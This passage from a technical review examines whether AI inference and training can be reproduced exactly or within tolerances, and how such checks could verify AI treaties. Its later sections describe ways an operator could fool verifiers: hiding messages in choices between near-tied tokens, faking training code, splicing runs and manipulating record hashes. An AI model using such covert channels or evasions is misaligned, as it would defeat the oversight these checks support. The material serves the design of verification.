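The first finding was that repeated runs of inference, the use of a trained model, usually produced identical bits if nothing about the setup changed. The tests used unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. A100s from two cloud companies produced the same bits, as did three products of the Hopper generation. An A40 and an A100 produced different bits, although both belong to the Ampere generation. The only random results came from a few routines that unpack compressed integer weights and let threads add to a shared total in no fixed order.

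Most of the apparent randomness comes from batching. A server answers many requests at once, and the number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, so the library may use a different routine. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected the result, but their number often did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, this effect disappeared while the model processed the prompt, but not while it generated the answer.

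To reproduce a result exactly, a checker therefore needs a record of:

- the exact model of GPU;
- the weights, in the number format that the server used;
- how the server divided the work among its GPUs;
- the versions of all software, and any custom code;
- the batch size each time the model ran.

Normally only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the server has to log one extra integer per pass through the model. If it processes new prompts and generates answers in the same pass, it must also log each request's stage and length.

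Cankaya's emulator copies the matrix units, the order of addition and the compiler's use of FMA. GPUs also compute functions such as exponentials with fast built-in approximations that are not correctly rounded. Cankaya ran one of these approximations on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table for the emulator to look up.

The test model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. When the GPU used CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA library, every intermediate number in the layer's feed-forward part matched on an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100. In the more complicated attention part, all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared matched on an A100, as did a complete pass through the model.

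cuBLAS was harder to emulate. On an L40 with a 256-token input, 71% of the results of one multiplication differed until Cankaya accounted for which routine cuBLAS chooses for each shape. With a catalog of these choices, the emulator matched the library on an A100 and an L40S at every length tested, and on an H100 for inputs of 250 tokens or more. With 100 tokens on the H100, 38% of the results of one multiplication still differed because cuBLAS used a proprietary routine that Cankaya had not worked out.

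Slow emulation may be acceptable if the checker examines only a random sample. If a fraction p of the records are false and the checker tests k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, this is 96%. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the arithmetic for such a sample in a day, or at least 30 with the extra work of emulation. That allowance for emulation looks optimistic next to Hawkeye's measurements. Its simulator performed about 3 billion operations per second, and at that speed the sample would need about 15,000 desktop processors. The computing actually needed depends on how much faster someone can make the emulator, or whether the checker can get the same model of GPU and skip emulation.

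Both emulators cover only NVIDIA chips. Other researchers have studied AMD's matrix units in the same way, so Cankaya expects the method to work on AMD's chips too. Neither emulator covers training. Hawkeye's simulated multiplication could be part of a training step, but the step also needs gradients, and some fast routines for calculating them add numbers in a random order unless the programmer selects a slower alternative.

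### Integers instead of rounding

Emulation would be unnecessary if the order of addition didn't affect the result. For integers, the order has no effect as long as the total never overflows. Many AI models on phones and small devices already use 8-bit integers because they are faster. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) tests whether this also makes their results reproducible.

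They first ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three different ARM processor designs. In single precision, all four gave identical outputs when they used the same software library. But changing only the library on one computer changed the outputs for all 1,000 test images. On average, 15 of the 23 binary digits after the first still agreed, and the predicted labels never changed. With 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical across all four computers and both libraries.

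They then tested two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two ARM processors that multiply integers with different instructions. All outputs matched for 500 images per model. The team also compared every intermediate result for 50 of the images and found no differences.

If the weights lie between −127 and 127 and the inputs between −128 and 127, no product is larger than 127 × 128 = 16,256. The sum of 131,072 such products is then at most 2,130,706,432, which is below the signed 32-bit integer limit of 2,147,483,647. The larger classifiers have at most 2,048 channels per layer, far fewer than 131,072.

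The integer versions were also faster than the single-precision ones. On the newer processor, MobileNetV2 ran 2.7 times as fast and ResNet50V2 ran 5 times as fast. The drawback is that the 8-bit models gave a different top label from their single-precision versions for 7 to 8% of the images.

Integer arithmetic doesn't guarantee matching results on every chip. Some Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that adds two products and stores the result in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, which the instruction cuts to 32,767. When this happens, the total depends on which products the program pairs. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra take this from Intel's documentation and did not test such processors. Newer Intel instructions avoid the problem by adding directly into 32 bits.

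A bigger limitation is that the study covers only image classifiers whose layers suit integer arithmetic. Language models also need exponentials, square roots and divisions. Open-1B therefore uses 8-bit multiplication with 32-bit integer totals for most of the matrix work and fixed-order floating-point arithmetic for the rest. To compute one of the gradients in the attention code, it adds numbers in 64-bit fixed point, the kind of integer sum that Hallberg and Adcroft brought to ocean models.

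### Four-bit numbers that behave like integers

CertiSum (Rhyner et al., November 2026) applies the same idea to floating-point numbers that are short enough to add without rounding. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format whose only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale.

If all the scales are 1, every product is a whole number of units of 0.25, and the largest, 6 × 6, is 144 units. A sum of 4,096 products is then at most 589,824 units. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly, so the matrix unit can add the products in any order without rounding. But if one block in each matrix has a scale of 256, a single product can reach 9.4 million units, and the sum of two such products may exceed the limit.

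While converting numbers to 4 bits, the program collects a few statistics that let it check, with little computation, whether the sum of the absolute values stays below 2^24 units. If it does, the chip's fast result must be exact. Otherwise, the program recalculates the sum with a slower exact method. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were below the limit. For attention and most of the gradient calculation, the program always uses the exact method because the check would rarely succeed.

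Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, and the model's state was bit-for-bit identical on both. On the AMD chips, it also stayed the same when they changed how the GPUs shared the work. For the larger inputs they tested, each step took 12 to 61% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. This slowdown is far smaller than Open-1B's, but the test was also far shorter and used a different baseline.

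Programmers have long used exact sums to remove the effect of order, but for double precision they needed thousands of bits or several bins. With 4-bit inputs, the chip's existing accumulator is often wide enough. The new part is a low-overhead way to prove this at run time.

### Neural networks compared with climate models

A neural network is in one important respect easier to match than a climate model: it repeats a few kinds of operation many times, whereas CESM has special rules for clouds, ice, soil and much else. Once someone has reproduced matrix multiplication, sums and a handful of functions for Qwen3-4B, they can reuse that work for many other language models. Cankaya inspected the code of a larger Qwen model that sends each token to only some of its weights and found no operation that the emulator lacked.

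Although low-precision formats make exact sums easier to compute, they make matching harder because each rounding changes the number more. Rhyner and colleagues split a model among four GPUs instead of two and counted how often its predicted next token changed. The token changed 18 times as often with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The arithmetic in AI software is also harder to inspect than in climate models. Climate modelers can usually choose the compiler and read the source code, but the order of addition in an AI model may depend on an undocumented matrix unit, a closed library and the number of people using the service at the time. Software updates can change the order too. Cankaya found that one update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5%, while a later update changed nothing.

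Such differences can help an auditor. If rerunning the computation with the reported GPU, software and batch size reproduces every bit of the output, that is evidence that the report is true. Code that gives the same bits for any batch size makes the output easier to reproduce, but the auditor can then no longer tell from the output whether the server was also processing requests that its owner did not report.

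## Accepting small differences in AI computations

Exact matching requires either slower arithmetic or detailed knowledge of the other party's chips and libraries. A checker can instead rerun an AI computation on any suitable machine and accept small differences, as SETI@home did when analyzing radio signals. Because a dishonest party could alter results within the accepted tolerance, it should be only slightly larger than the differences between honest runs on different machines. To set the tolerance, the checker can calculate how large rounding errors could get or measure how large they are in practice. These two methods give very different tolerances, even for a single dot product.

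### One dot product

Suppose a program multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds the products in single precision. Dot products in language models are often this long. If the numbers are random and evenly spread between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the products average 1/4 and add up to about 1,024. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the result is typically about 20 away from zero.

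Each rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2^-24 of its size, or about 6 × 10^-8. A product can go through 4,096 roundings, one when the program multiplies and up to 4,095 as it adds. If every rounding pushed the result the same way, the error could reach about

$$n\,u\sum|x_i| = 4096 \times 2^{-24} \times 1024 = 0.25.$$

In practice some roundings go up and others go down. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, therefore also calculate a probable limit. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, about 4√n can replace n, and an honest sum stays within the limit at least 99.93% of the time:

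$$4\sqrt{n}\,u\sum|x_i| = 4 \times 64 \times 2^{-24} \times 1024 \approx 0.016.$$

Even this is pessimistic, because it treats the running total as if it were as large as the sum of the absolute values. In the example, the total after k terms is typically about √k/3, and each addition is off by roughly 0.4u times the total. Independent errors of this size combine to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(0.4\,u\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{3}\right)^2} \approx \frac{0.4\,u\,n}{3\sqrt{2}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

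The typical error is therefore about 10,000 times smaller than the worst case and several hundred times smaller than the probable limit.

The worst case also depends on the order of addition. If the program adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, each product goes through only 12 additions, and the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.0008. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for AI training, bases its tolerances on the depth of this tree of additions and allows no difference where the order is fixed.

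The tolerance should depend on the size of the terms, because the result itself may be close to zero. Badash and colleagues give the example of

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001,$$

which is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0, an error of 100% relative to the correct answer. The absolute values of the terms add up to about 131,000, however, and for four terms of that size the worst-case limit is about 0.03. By that standard both results are acceptable.

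### Limits for each operation

Yao and colleagues propose TAO, a protocol that applies such limits to whole neural networks. It treats a network as a graph of 1,000 to 5,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications, and gives each operation a theoretical limit and a measured one.

Many operations consist of several steps. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into probabilities by subtracting the largest score, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing. For a step that computes f from inputs x_i with errors of at most ε_i, the theoretical limit is

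$$\varepsilon_f = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\varepsilon_i + u\,|f|.$$

The error in an operation's output combines the effect of earlier errors with the new rounding. If the input to an exponential is off by 10^-6, the output is off by about one part in a million, plus the error from computing the exponential. Yao and colleagues wrote such rules for more than 30 common operations.

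They don't carry the limits from one operation to the next, because worst-case errors multiply. If each of 36 layers could at worst double an incoming error, the final limit would be almost 70 billion times the first. Real errors grow much less. In an image classifier and two language models, the average difference between GPUs stayed between about 10^-6 and 10^-5 from the first operation to the last, apart from a few spikes.

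To find the measured limits, the team ran 50 inputs through each model on four kinds of NVIDIA GPU. For every operation and pair of GPUs, they recorded percentiles of the differences between the two outputs, such as the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum. They then took the largest value of each percentile across all inputs and pairs, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. Each operation therefore has a separate limit for each percentile, and its output can fail because one number is far off or many numbers are slightly off.

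For Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, most measured errors were between 10^-6 and 10^-5, and most theoretical limits were between 10^-3 and 10^-2. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, measured errors were generally 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The gap was much narrower for the image classifier.

### How TAO settles a challenge

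TAO accepts a result unless someone challenges it in time. The provider and the challenger each put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits money. The process works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the graph, together with the measured limits, so that nobody can change them later.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes hashes of the input and output.
3. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the model. If the output differs by more than the measured limits, they can open a challenge.
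4. The provider divides the graph into parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each part. The challenger reruns the parts in order and names the first one whose output exceeds the limits, which means accepting everything before it. They divide that part again and continue until one operation is left.
5. Both sides now agree on the inputs to that operation. If the provider's output is outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses. If it is inside, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the tighter measured limits.

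The search replaces a limit for the whole network with a limit for one operation. Gensyn's Verde uses a similar search but relies on exact matches. With TAO, searching BERT-large, an older language model, took about 11 rounds when the provider split the graph in two each time, and about three when the provider split it into 12 or more parts. Across four models, the challenger's share of a dispute took 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

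Yao and colleagues tried 1,000 honest runs for each of three models, and none led to a dispute. That is encouraging, but even if 0.3% of honest runs caused false alarms, a set of 1,000 would have none about 5% of the time. They also ran the tests on the same kinds of GPU they had used to set the limits. They acknowledge that a new chip or library could push honest results outside those limits, which would then have to be measured again.

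TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, but that figure compares two single-precision runs, and most providers use 16-bit or shorter numbers. Its theoretical limits also assume that every operation rounds to the nearest number, which NVIDIA's matrix units don't do. TAO would need new limits before it could check large models as companies normally run them.

### Checking randomly sampled text

Language model outputs are harder to compare because the software usually picks each token at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software is more likely to pick tokens with high scores. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change the choice, and the rest of the text may be completely different. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, concludes that a checker must align its rerun with the original output before comparing the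 two.

Such changes are rare. *MarginGate* (2026) studied models that always pick the token with the highest logit, and found that changes happened mostly when the top two logits were nearly tied. For Llama 3.1 8B, rechecking the closest 19% of choices was enough to make the output deterministic.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids the alignment problem by giving the model the provider's complete text. The verifier then calculates the logits at every position from the provider's reported tokens, so one changed token doesn't affect the comparison of later ones. This also takes less GPU time than generating the text again, since a GPU can typically process existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

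The verifier must also reproduce the random choices. Common sampling software multiplies a random number g_i by the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the text is. It adds the result to each logit ℓ_i and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider shares its random seed, the verifier can generate the same g_i. The score for a reported token t is the difference between the highest total and that token's total:

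$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose the verifier's totals are 3.52 for "rain", 3.51 for "snow" and −1.20 for "sand". If the provider reported "rain", the score would be 0. "Snow" would score 0.01, which could easily be due to rounding, but "sand" would score 4.72. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from honest providers matched the verifier's choice and so scored 0.

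The verifier can usually learn little from a single token, because a model with the wrong settings picks the same token as a correctly configured one most of the time. It therefore scores many tokens, caps the few extreme scores, and compares the average score with a threshold set from trusted runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three language models, using hundreds of thousands of tokens per setup. Honest setups ran the model on one GPU or split it among four, using A100s or H200s. Each of the other setups had one wrong setting. The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The numbers measure how well the average score separates wrong setups from honest ones when the false alarm rate is below 1%. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

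| Tokens averaged | Wrong random seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Karvonen and colleagues' best-known result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999, but that score averages over all false alarm rates. With false alarms held below 1%, near-perfect detection took about 1,000 tokens. Even a 1% rate is twice what NCAR's modelers aim for, and it would give an honest provider about ten false alarms in 1,000 batches of output.

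The small temperature change went undetected because results from honest providers already varied too much between different GPUs. When the verifier used the same kind of GPU, the same software and the same division of work as the provider, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens. Combining the scores in a way that instead gives more weight to rare large differences also helped detect the smallest deviations.

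The verifier also has to decide which setups count as honest. A correctly configured run of Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different software package, Hugging Face's, produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of the honest group in their main analysis. Climate modelers make the same kind of judgment when they choose a reference ensemble.

In November 2025, the team also tried the method on five companies that publicly offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the token with the highest logit, so they didn't need a shared seed. Two companies scored close to the setup they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A failed test therefore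 shows that the setup differs from the reference, but not whether anyone intended to deceive.

If the provider also records information from inside the model, the verifier needs far fewer tokens. For each token, a second version of DiFR compresses the thousands of numbers in a layer's output into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with two tokens, or with four when false alarms had to stay below 1%. Fingerprints can show that the model processed the text but not that it chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications.

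### Restarting from recorded values

Restarting from recorded values works for training too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing a cloud provider that keeps its model's weights secret. It covers inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a client's data.

AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers and, in training, a few consecutive steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the client their hashes. Ideally, the client chooses which blocks to check only after receiving all of them. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, then does the checking. It confirms that the saved values match the hashes exactly, reruns the block, and accepts the provider's output y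 if its own result ŷ satisfies

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \le \tau,$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares and τ is the tolerance. The outputs of one block are the inputs of the next, so if every block passes, the chain leads back to the original model and the client's own data.

When each block covered four layers and eight steps, recording made the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B take 21% longer and required 146 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took about 48 seconds. The run had 128 steps and the model has 32 layers, which makes 128 blocks. Checking them one after another would take about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training itself. Clients can check blocks in parallel or check only a random sample.

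Larger blocks require less recording, but rounding errors grow more within each one. Jin and colleagues ran the models on an NVIDIA GPU and the checks on an Intel processor, and found that the differences increased with the number of layers and the number of steps in a block.

The weights after fine-tuning still agreed closely, even in 16-bit bfloat16. One likely reason is that both machines start from the same recorded weights, and a few training steps hardly change them. If a block of training changes the weights by 0.1% and the two machines' results differ by 0.01% of the weights, that difference is a tenth of the change made by training. A test of training might therefore work better if it compared the changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves.

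Jin and colleagues didn't measure how often honest blocks fail. They consider false alarms unlikely because the tampering they tested changed the results by several orders of magnitude more than rounding did. They used one kind of GPU and one kind of processor, so their experiments can't show how well a single tolerance would work across many machines.

Another problem with a fixed tolerance is that many small differences could each pass during a long training run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which deals with training that protects personal data, addresses this by counting the borderline cases that the checker accepts and stopping the run if there are too many of them. The checker reruns a step in single precision and, if the difference is unusually large, again in double precision.

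Climate modelers let errors grow and compare summary statistics instead. Restarting from saved states would help them less, because even a single step of CAM5 contains many thresholds that can magnify a tiny difference. Neural networks have fewer such thresholds. The main ones are the choice of the next token and, in some models, the choice of which weights process each token. DiFR avoids the first by using the provider's tokens, and Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for breaking near-ties.

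A check that restarts from recorded values can also show more than the climate test, which doesn't connect any particular number to a particular calculation. In AFTUNE, a block passes only if rerunning it from the recorded inputs gives the recorded outputs, within the tolerance.

### The gap left by 16-bit numbers

Tolerances become much less useful at the precision that most AI models use. The bfloat16 format has only 8 significant binary digits, so u is 2^-8. If a program added the 4,096 products from the earlier example entirely in bfloat16, n × u would be 16. The worst-case formula is valid only when n × u is below 1, so it would no longer give a limit on the error.

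AI chips avoid the worst of this by adding in single precision or something close to it, then rounding the final result to bfloat16. That rounding causes by far the largest error. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a result near 20 can be off by 0.06, more than 2,000 times the typical error of the single-precision sum.

For inference in bfloat16, Jin and colleagues found that the differences between machines running the model correctly were about as large as changes that could alter its answer, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. In single precision, the differences between correct runs were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the overlap disappeared. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend single precision as the minimum for checking inference. A provider that normally uses 16-bit numbers would have to give up speed to meet that standard.

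DiFR's results with bfloat16 models are consistent with this. Averaging thousands of tokens can reveal a wrong setting that affects all of them slightly, but it provides little information about any single answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, at the batch sizes they recommend, the test checks the batch as a whole and not each text in it.

More precise measurement of the differences that arise in correct computations helps only up to a point. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) studied a test for hardware faults in matrix multiplication. If C = AB, the row sums of C should equal A times the vector of row sums of B, apart from rounding. Khosla ran 20,000 correct bfloat16 multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA T4, which gave about 80 million row comparisons. Khosla then fitted a curve to the largest differences to set a threshold that should cause only one false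 alarm in a million multiplications. The threshold is about 3 × 10^-6 of the sum of the terms' absolute values.

Khosla then flipped single bits in the results. The test detected 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% goal Khosla had set before collecting any data. It detected none of the 600 errors introduced in the last three binary digits, because they were too small to distinguish from rounding.

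Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, found a case in which no tolerance can work. The experiment used a language model with 8-bit integer weights. Its integer sums are exact, so software libraries can differ only when they multiply each sum by two scale factors and round the result to bfloat16. Chen introduced five kinds of error into this stage, such as an extra rounding, and tested them in 196 layers of the model. The smallest tolerance that accepts legitimate differences is one bfloat16 spacing, and checks with that tolerance missed four of the five kinds of error every time. These errors never moved a result by more than one spacing, and legitimate differences can move it just as far.

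Chen's solution is to return to exact matching by making both scale factors powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters. With these factors, two GPU libraries produced identical bits in all 196 layers, compared with 8 layers under the original factors. They also produced the same text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. The new factors changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between −0.28% and +0.48%. Chen ran every test on one RTX 4090, so the results don't show whether outputs would match across different chips.

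## What changes when the parties are rivals

Chen controlled both sides of the comparison and could change the scale factors until the two libraries agreed. Rival governments would not have that control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A verifier would have to confirm that the operator of a data center did the work it declared.

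One way is to rerun part of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest rerunning inference on a random sample of prompts, and training between randomly chosen pairs of neighboring checkpoints. (Their first author is Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND, not Allison Baker of NCAR.)

Scientists have spent decades working out which differences between two runs are harmless. Their methods work on dissimilar hardware, and a neural network's arithmetic is more uniform than a climate model's. It therefore seems reasonable to use the same methods between states. This argument has five premises:

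1. Both sides want to find errors.
2. Both sides accept the same reference.
3. Both sides can see the code, compilers and settings.
4. Differences arise by accident, so random variation describes them.
5. A dispute can wait until experts have investigated it.

### Wanting to find errors

Climate modelers want to find errors. When a trial version of CESM failed on Mira, the investigation uncovered a bug, which benefited everyone. BOINC projects get reliable results even though some volunteers cheat, which suggests that checks can make up for bad intentions, at least when cheaters gain little and the server can always send the same task to another unrelated host.

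Cankaya's paper on exact inference checks assumes a more serious opponent, a "covert adversary". The term comes from a 2010 paper by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cankaya uses it for a party that exploits any gap in the monitoring and complies only when cheating is likely to be caught. This could describe a state that values a treaty but also wants a secret advantage.

A simple model shows what a check has to achieve. Let G be the operator's gain from cheating and L its loss if the other side punishes it. Let P be the chance of punishment if it cheats, and f the chance if it is honest. Cheating pays if

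$$G > (P - f)\,L.$$

If an operator loses twice as much from punishment as it gains by cheating, deterring it requires P − f to be at least one half, where P is the probability of punishing a cheater and f is the probability of punishing an honest operator. The verifier therefore doesn't have to catch every breach. But punishing honest operators weakens deterrence as much as missing cheaters does, because an operator that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

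Random sampling works well against this kind of opponent. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post that explains a draft proposal by Cankaya, gives the rule of thumb that if n random checks produce no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the records are false. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the fraction of false records. At that confidence level, 300 clean checks limit cheating to 1% of the workload, and 10,000 limit it to 0.03%, regardless of the size of the data center. A single forged record would probably go undetected, but large-scale training takes thousands of chips and several months, so an operator would have to forge many records to hide it.

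### Whose machine is the reference

MLPerf shows that rivals can accept a common reference, even one that a competitor helped to produce. But its members wanted a benchmark and could leave if they disliked the rules. When the parties are states, the choice of reference could determine which one is accused, much as NCAR's use of reference runs without FMA counted against the version of MPAS-A that used FMA.

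An operator could also corrupt the reference. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns from a recording how much current a GPU draws during permitted work. It detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared inference. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Numerical tolerances have a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues base theirs on the largest difference between any two machines, so one deliberately inaccurate machine could loosen the limits for all of them.

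Some proposals would avoid this by using a machine that both sides control. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a data center that both sides have verified and that can run checks without exposing private data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose smaller "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure.

According to the forum post, a shared chip is unlikely because decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both trusted. In Cankaya's draft, each side instead puts its own computer in a sealed room at the data center. The model and data arrive as light through optical fiber, so the two sides' electronics never touch. Both computers repeat the calculation, and the verifier's computer can send out only a signed verdict. If it can't reproduce the result, the case could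 go to a third computer maintained by a neutral party, or to a team that comes in person.

If the calculation is bitwise reproducible on both computers, neither has to serve as the reference. Any machine that follows the agreed rules gives the same answer, as with CERN's correctly rounded functions. The negotiators would have to agree on rules instead of a machine. Rules are easier to inspect, but the choice isn't neutral, because rules that copy one chip's order of addition let that chip run at full speed while slowing down the others.

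The choice of method also determines who bears the burden. If the operator has to use slower arithmetic, its whole workload slows down. Cankaya cites a company that lost about 20% of its throughput by making its results independent of batch size. For an operator with 100,000 GPUs, that would be like losing 20,000 of them. DeepSeek reports only a minimal slowdown for similar software. In a reciprocal treaty, the state with more chips would lose more computing power.

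Emulation shifts the extra computation to the verifier, who does it only for the sampled requests. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests would take about 1/100,000 of the computation behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models. Hawkeye's emulator is 100,000 times slower than a GPU, so a verifier using it would still need roughly as many processors as the operators have GPUs.

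### Closed chips and dishonest code

MLPerf's submitters disclose their source code, but NVIDIA keeps many details of its chips and libraries private. Outsiders could work out some of these details only because anyone can rent an H100. If a state used chips that it never sold abroad, the verifier would need either the manufacturer's rounding rules for those chips or a few sample chips.

The operator's own code and weights are more sensitive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose letting the verifier's software examine them inside a trusted cluster, whose output could be as little as "compliant" or "not compliant". Such a brief report protects secrets but makes it hard to find out why a rerun failed. Daley considers this trade-off basic to arms control, because any additional assurance may reveal something of strategic value.

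Even complete disclosure isn't enough if the operator writes its code to deceive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe "training" code that ignores what the model should learn and overwrites its weights with finished values hidden in the data. A rerun would match bit for bit without showing how the operator really trained the model. An operator could also splice together pieces of different training runs. Each piece would match when rerun, and a random sample would probably miss the few joins.

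Researchers have proposed several defenses. The verifier can require code with the normal structure of training, in which one part measures the prediction error, another calculates the gradient, and a short rule updates the weights. It can then replace the gradient calculation with its own. It can also require a random order for the data, test whether each checkpoint has memorized the most recent training data, and check every segment for splices using tests that take little compute. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments, and new attacks may get around them.

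### Differences that someone chose

NCAR's test assumes that harmless differences are random. FMA already makes that assumption less reliable, and a rival could weaken it further by deliberately choosing differences that look random.

When two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can pick either one and blame rounding, and a series of such choices can encode a secret message. A verifier that reads every outgoing word would still see only ordinary text. Suppose the operator can choose between two tokens once in every hundred tokens without failing the check. A service that generates a billion tokens a day could then leak 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a day. At that rate, leaking a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take about 220 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about two seconds.

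A tolerance can also undermine the sampling of records. To save storage and protect users' privacy, the operator might keep only records whose hashes fall in a certain range, say 1% of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that the operator could slightly alter the logits in a forged record until its hash falls outside that range. The first try would succeed 99% of the time. An exact rerun would expose large enough alterations, but only if the verifier still had the record. The researchers consider it more practical for the verifier to collect all the hashes and then choose which records the operator must keep.

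Cankaya argues for exact matches because of such tricks. Statistical checks can limit how much an adversary hides, but they can't reduce it to zero. If an honest rerun reproduces every bit, the operator can no longer blame rounding for a difference, and the rounding errors help confirm the setup the operator reported.

### Making an exact rerun possible

Exact matching is useful only if honest operators can pass. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference, with a remedy for each:

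| Obstacle | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness, as in the choice of tokens | Record the random seeds and share them |
| Models that use only some of their weights for each token, where the choice can depend on other requests | Rerun whole batches |
| Rounding that depends on the order of addition or the number format | Use integers of a fixed size, or fully deterministic hardware and software |
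| Integer overflow | Let totals wrap around instead of capping them |
| Different rounding rules, for example in division | Agree on the same rules |
| Hardware errors | Repeat calculations that differ greatly |

The remedy for overflow works because integer addition with wrapping gives the same result in any order, and that result is correct as long as it fits in the integer's range, even if a running total doesn't. For example, 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127. If sums are capped at those limits, (127 + 50) − 50 becomes 127 − 50 = 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) is 127. With wrapping, 127 + 50 becomes −79, and subtracting 50 wraps the total back to 127.

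Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that exactly repeatable inference looks feasible, and note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. Cankaya later tested several models on NVIDIA GPUs without switching to integers, and the results support that conclusion for those models. Switching to integers can change a model's answers, as it did for Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's image classifiers.

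Hardware errors may be a bigger problem than the list suggests. It cites studies that found one to thirty random memory errors per billion device-hours, or at most about 26 a year in a data center with 100,000 such devices. But these figures leave out faulty processors, which caused many of the wrong results in volunteer computing.

The remedies cover inference. For training, Baker, Kulp and colleagues say a verifier could eliminate each source of variation, possibly at significant cost, or model it statistically. Some proposals therefore start with a treaty that permits inference and bans training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. Checking training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

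### False alarms between rivals

McIntosh could study LHC@home's unexplained mismatches for years because nothing urgent depended on them. MLPerf has about three weeks for disputes, but its members have agreed on a procedure and can often fix a submission. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a dangerous model may feel it has to act within days.

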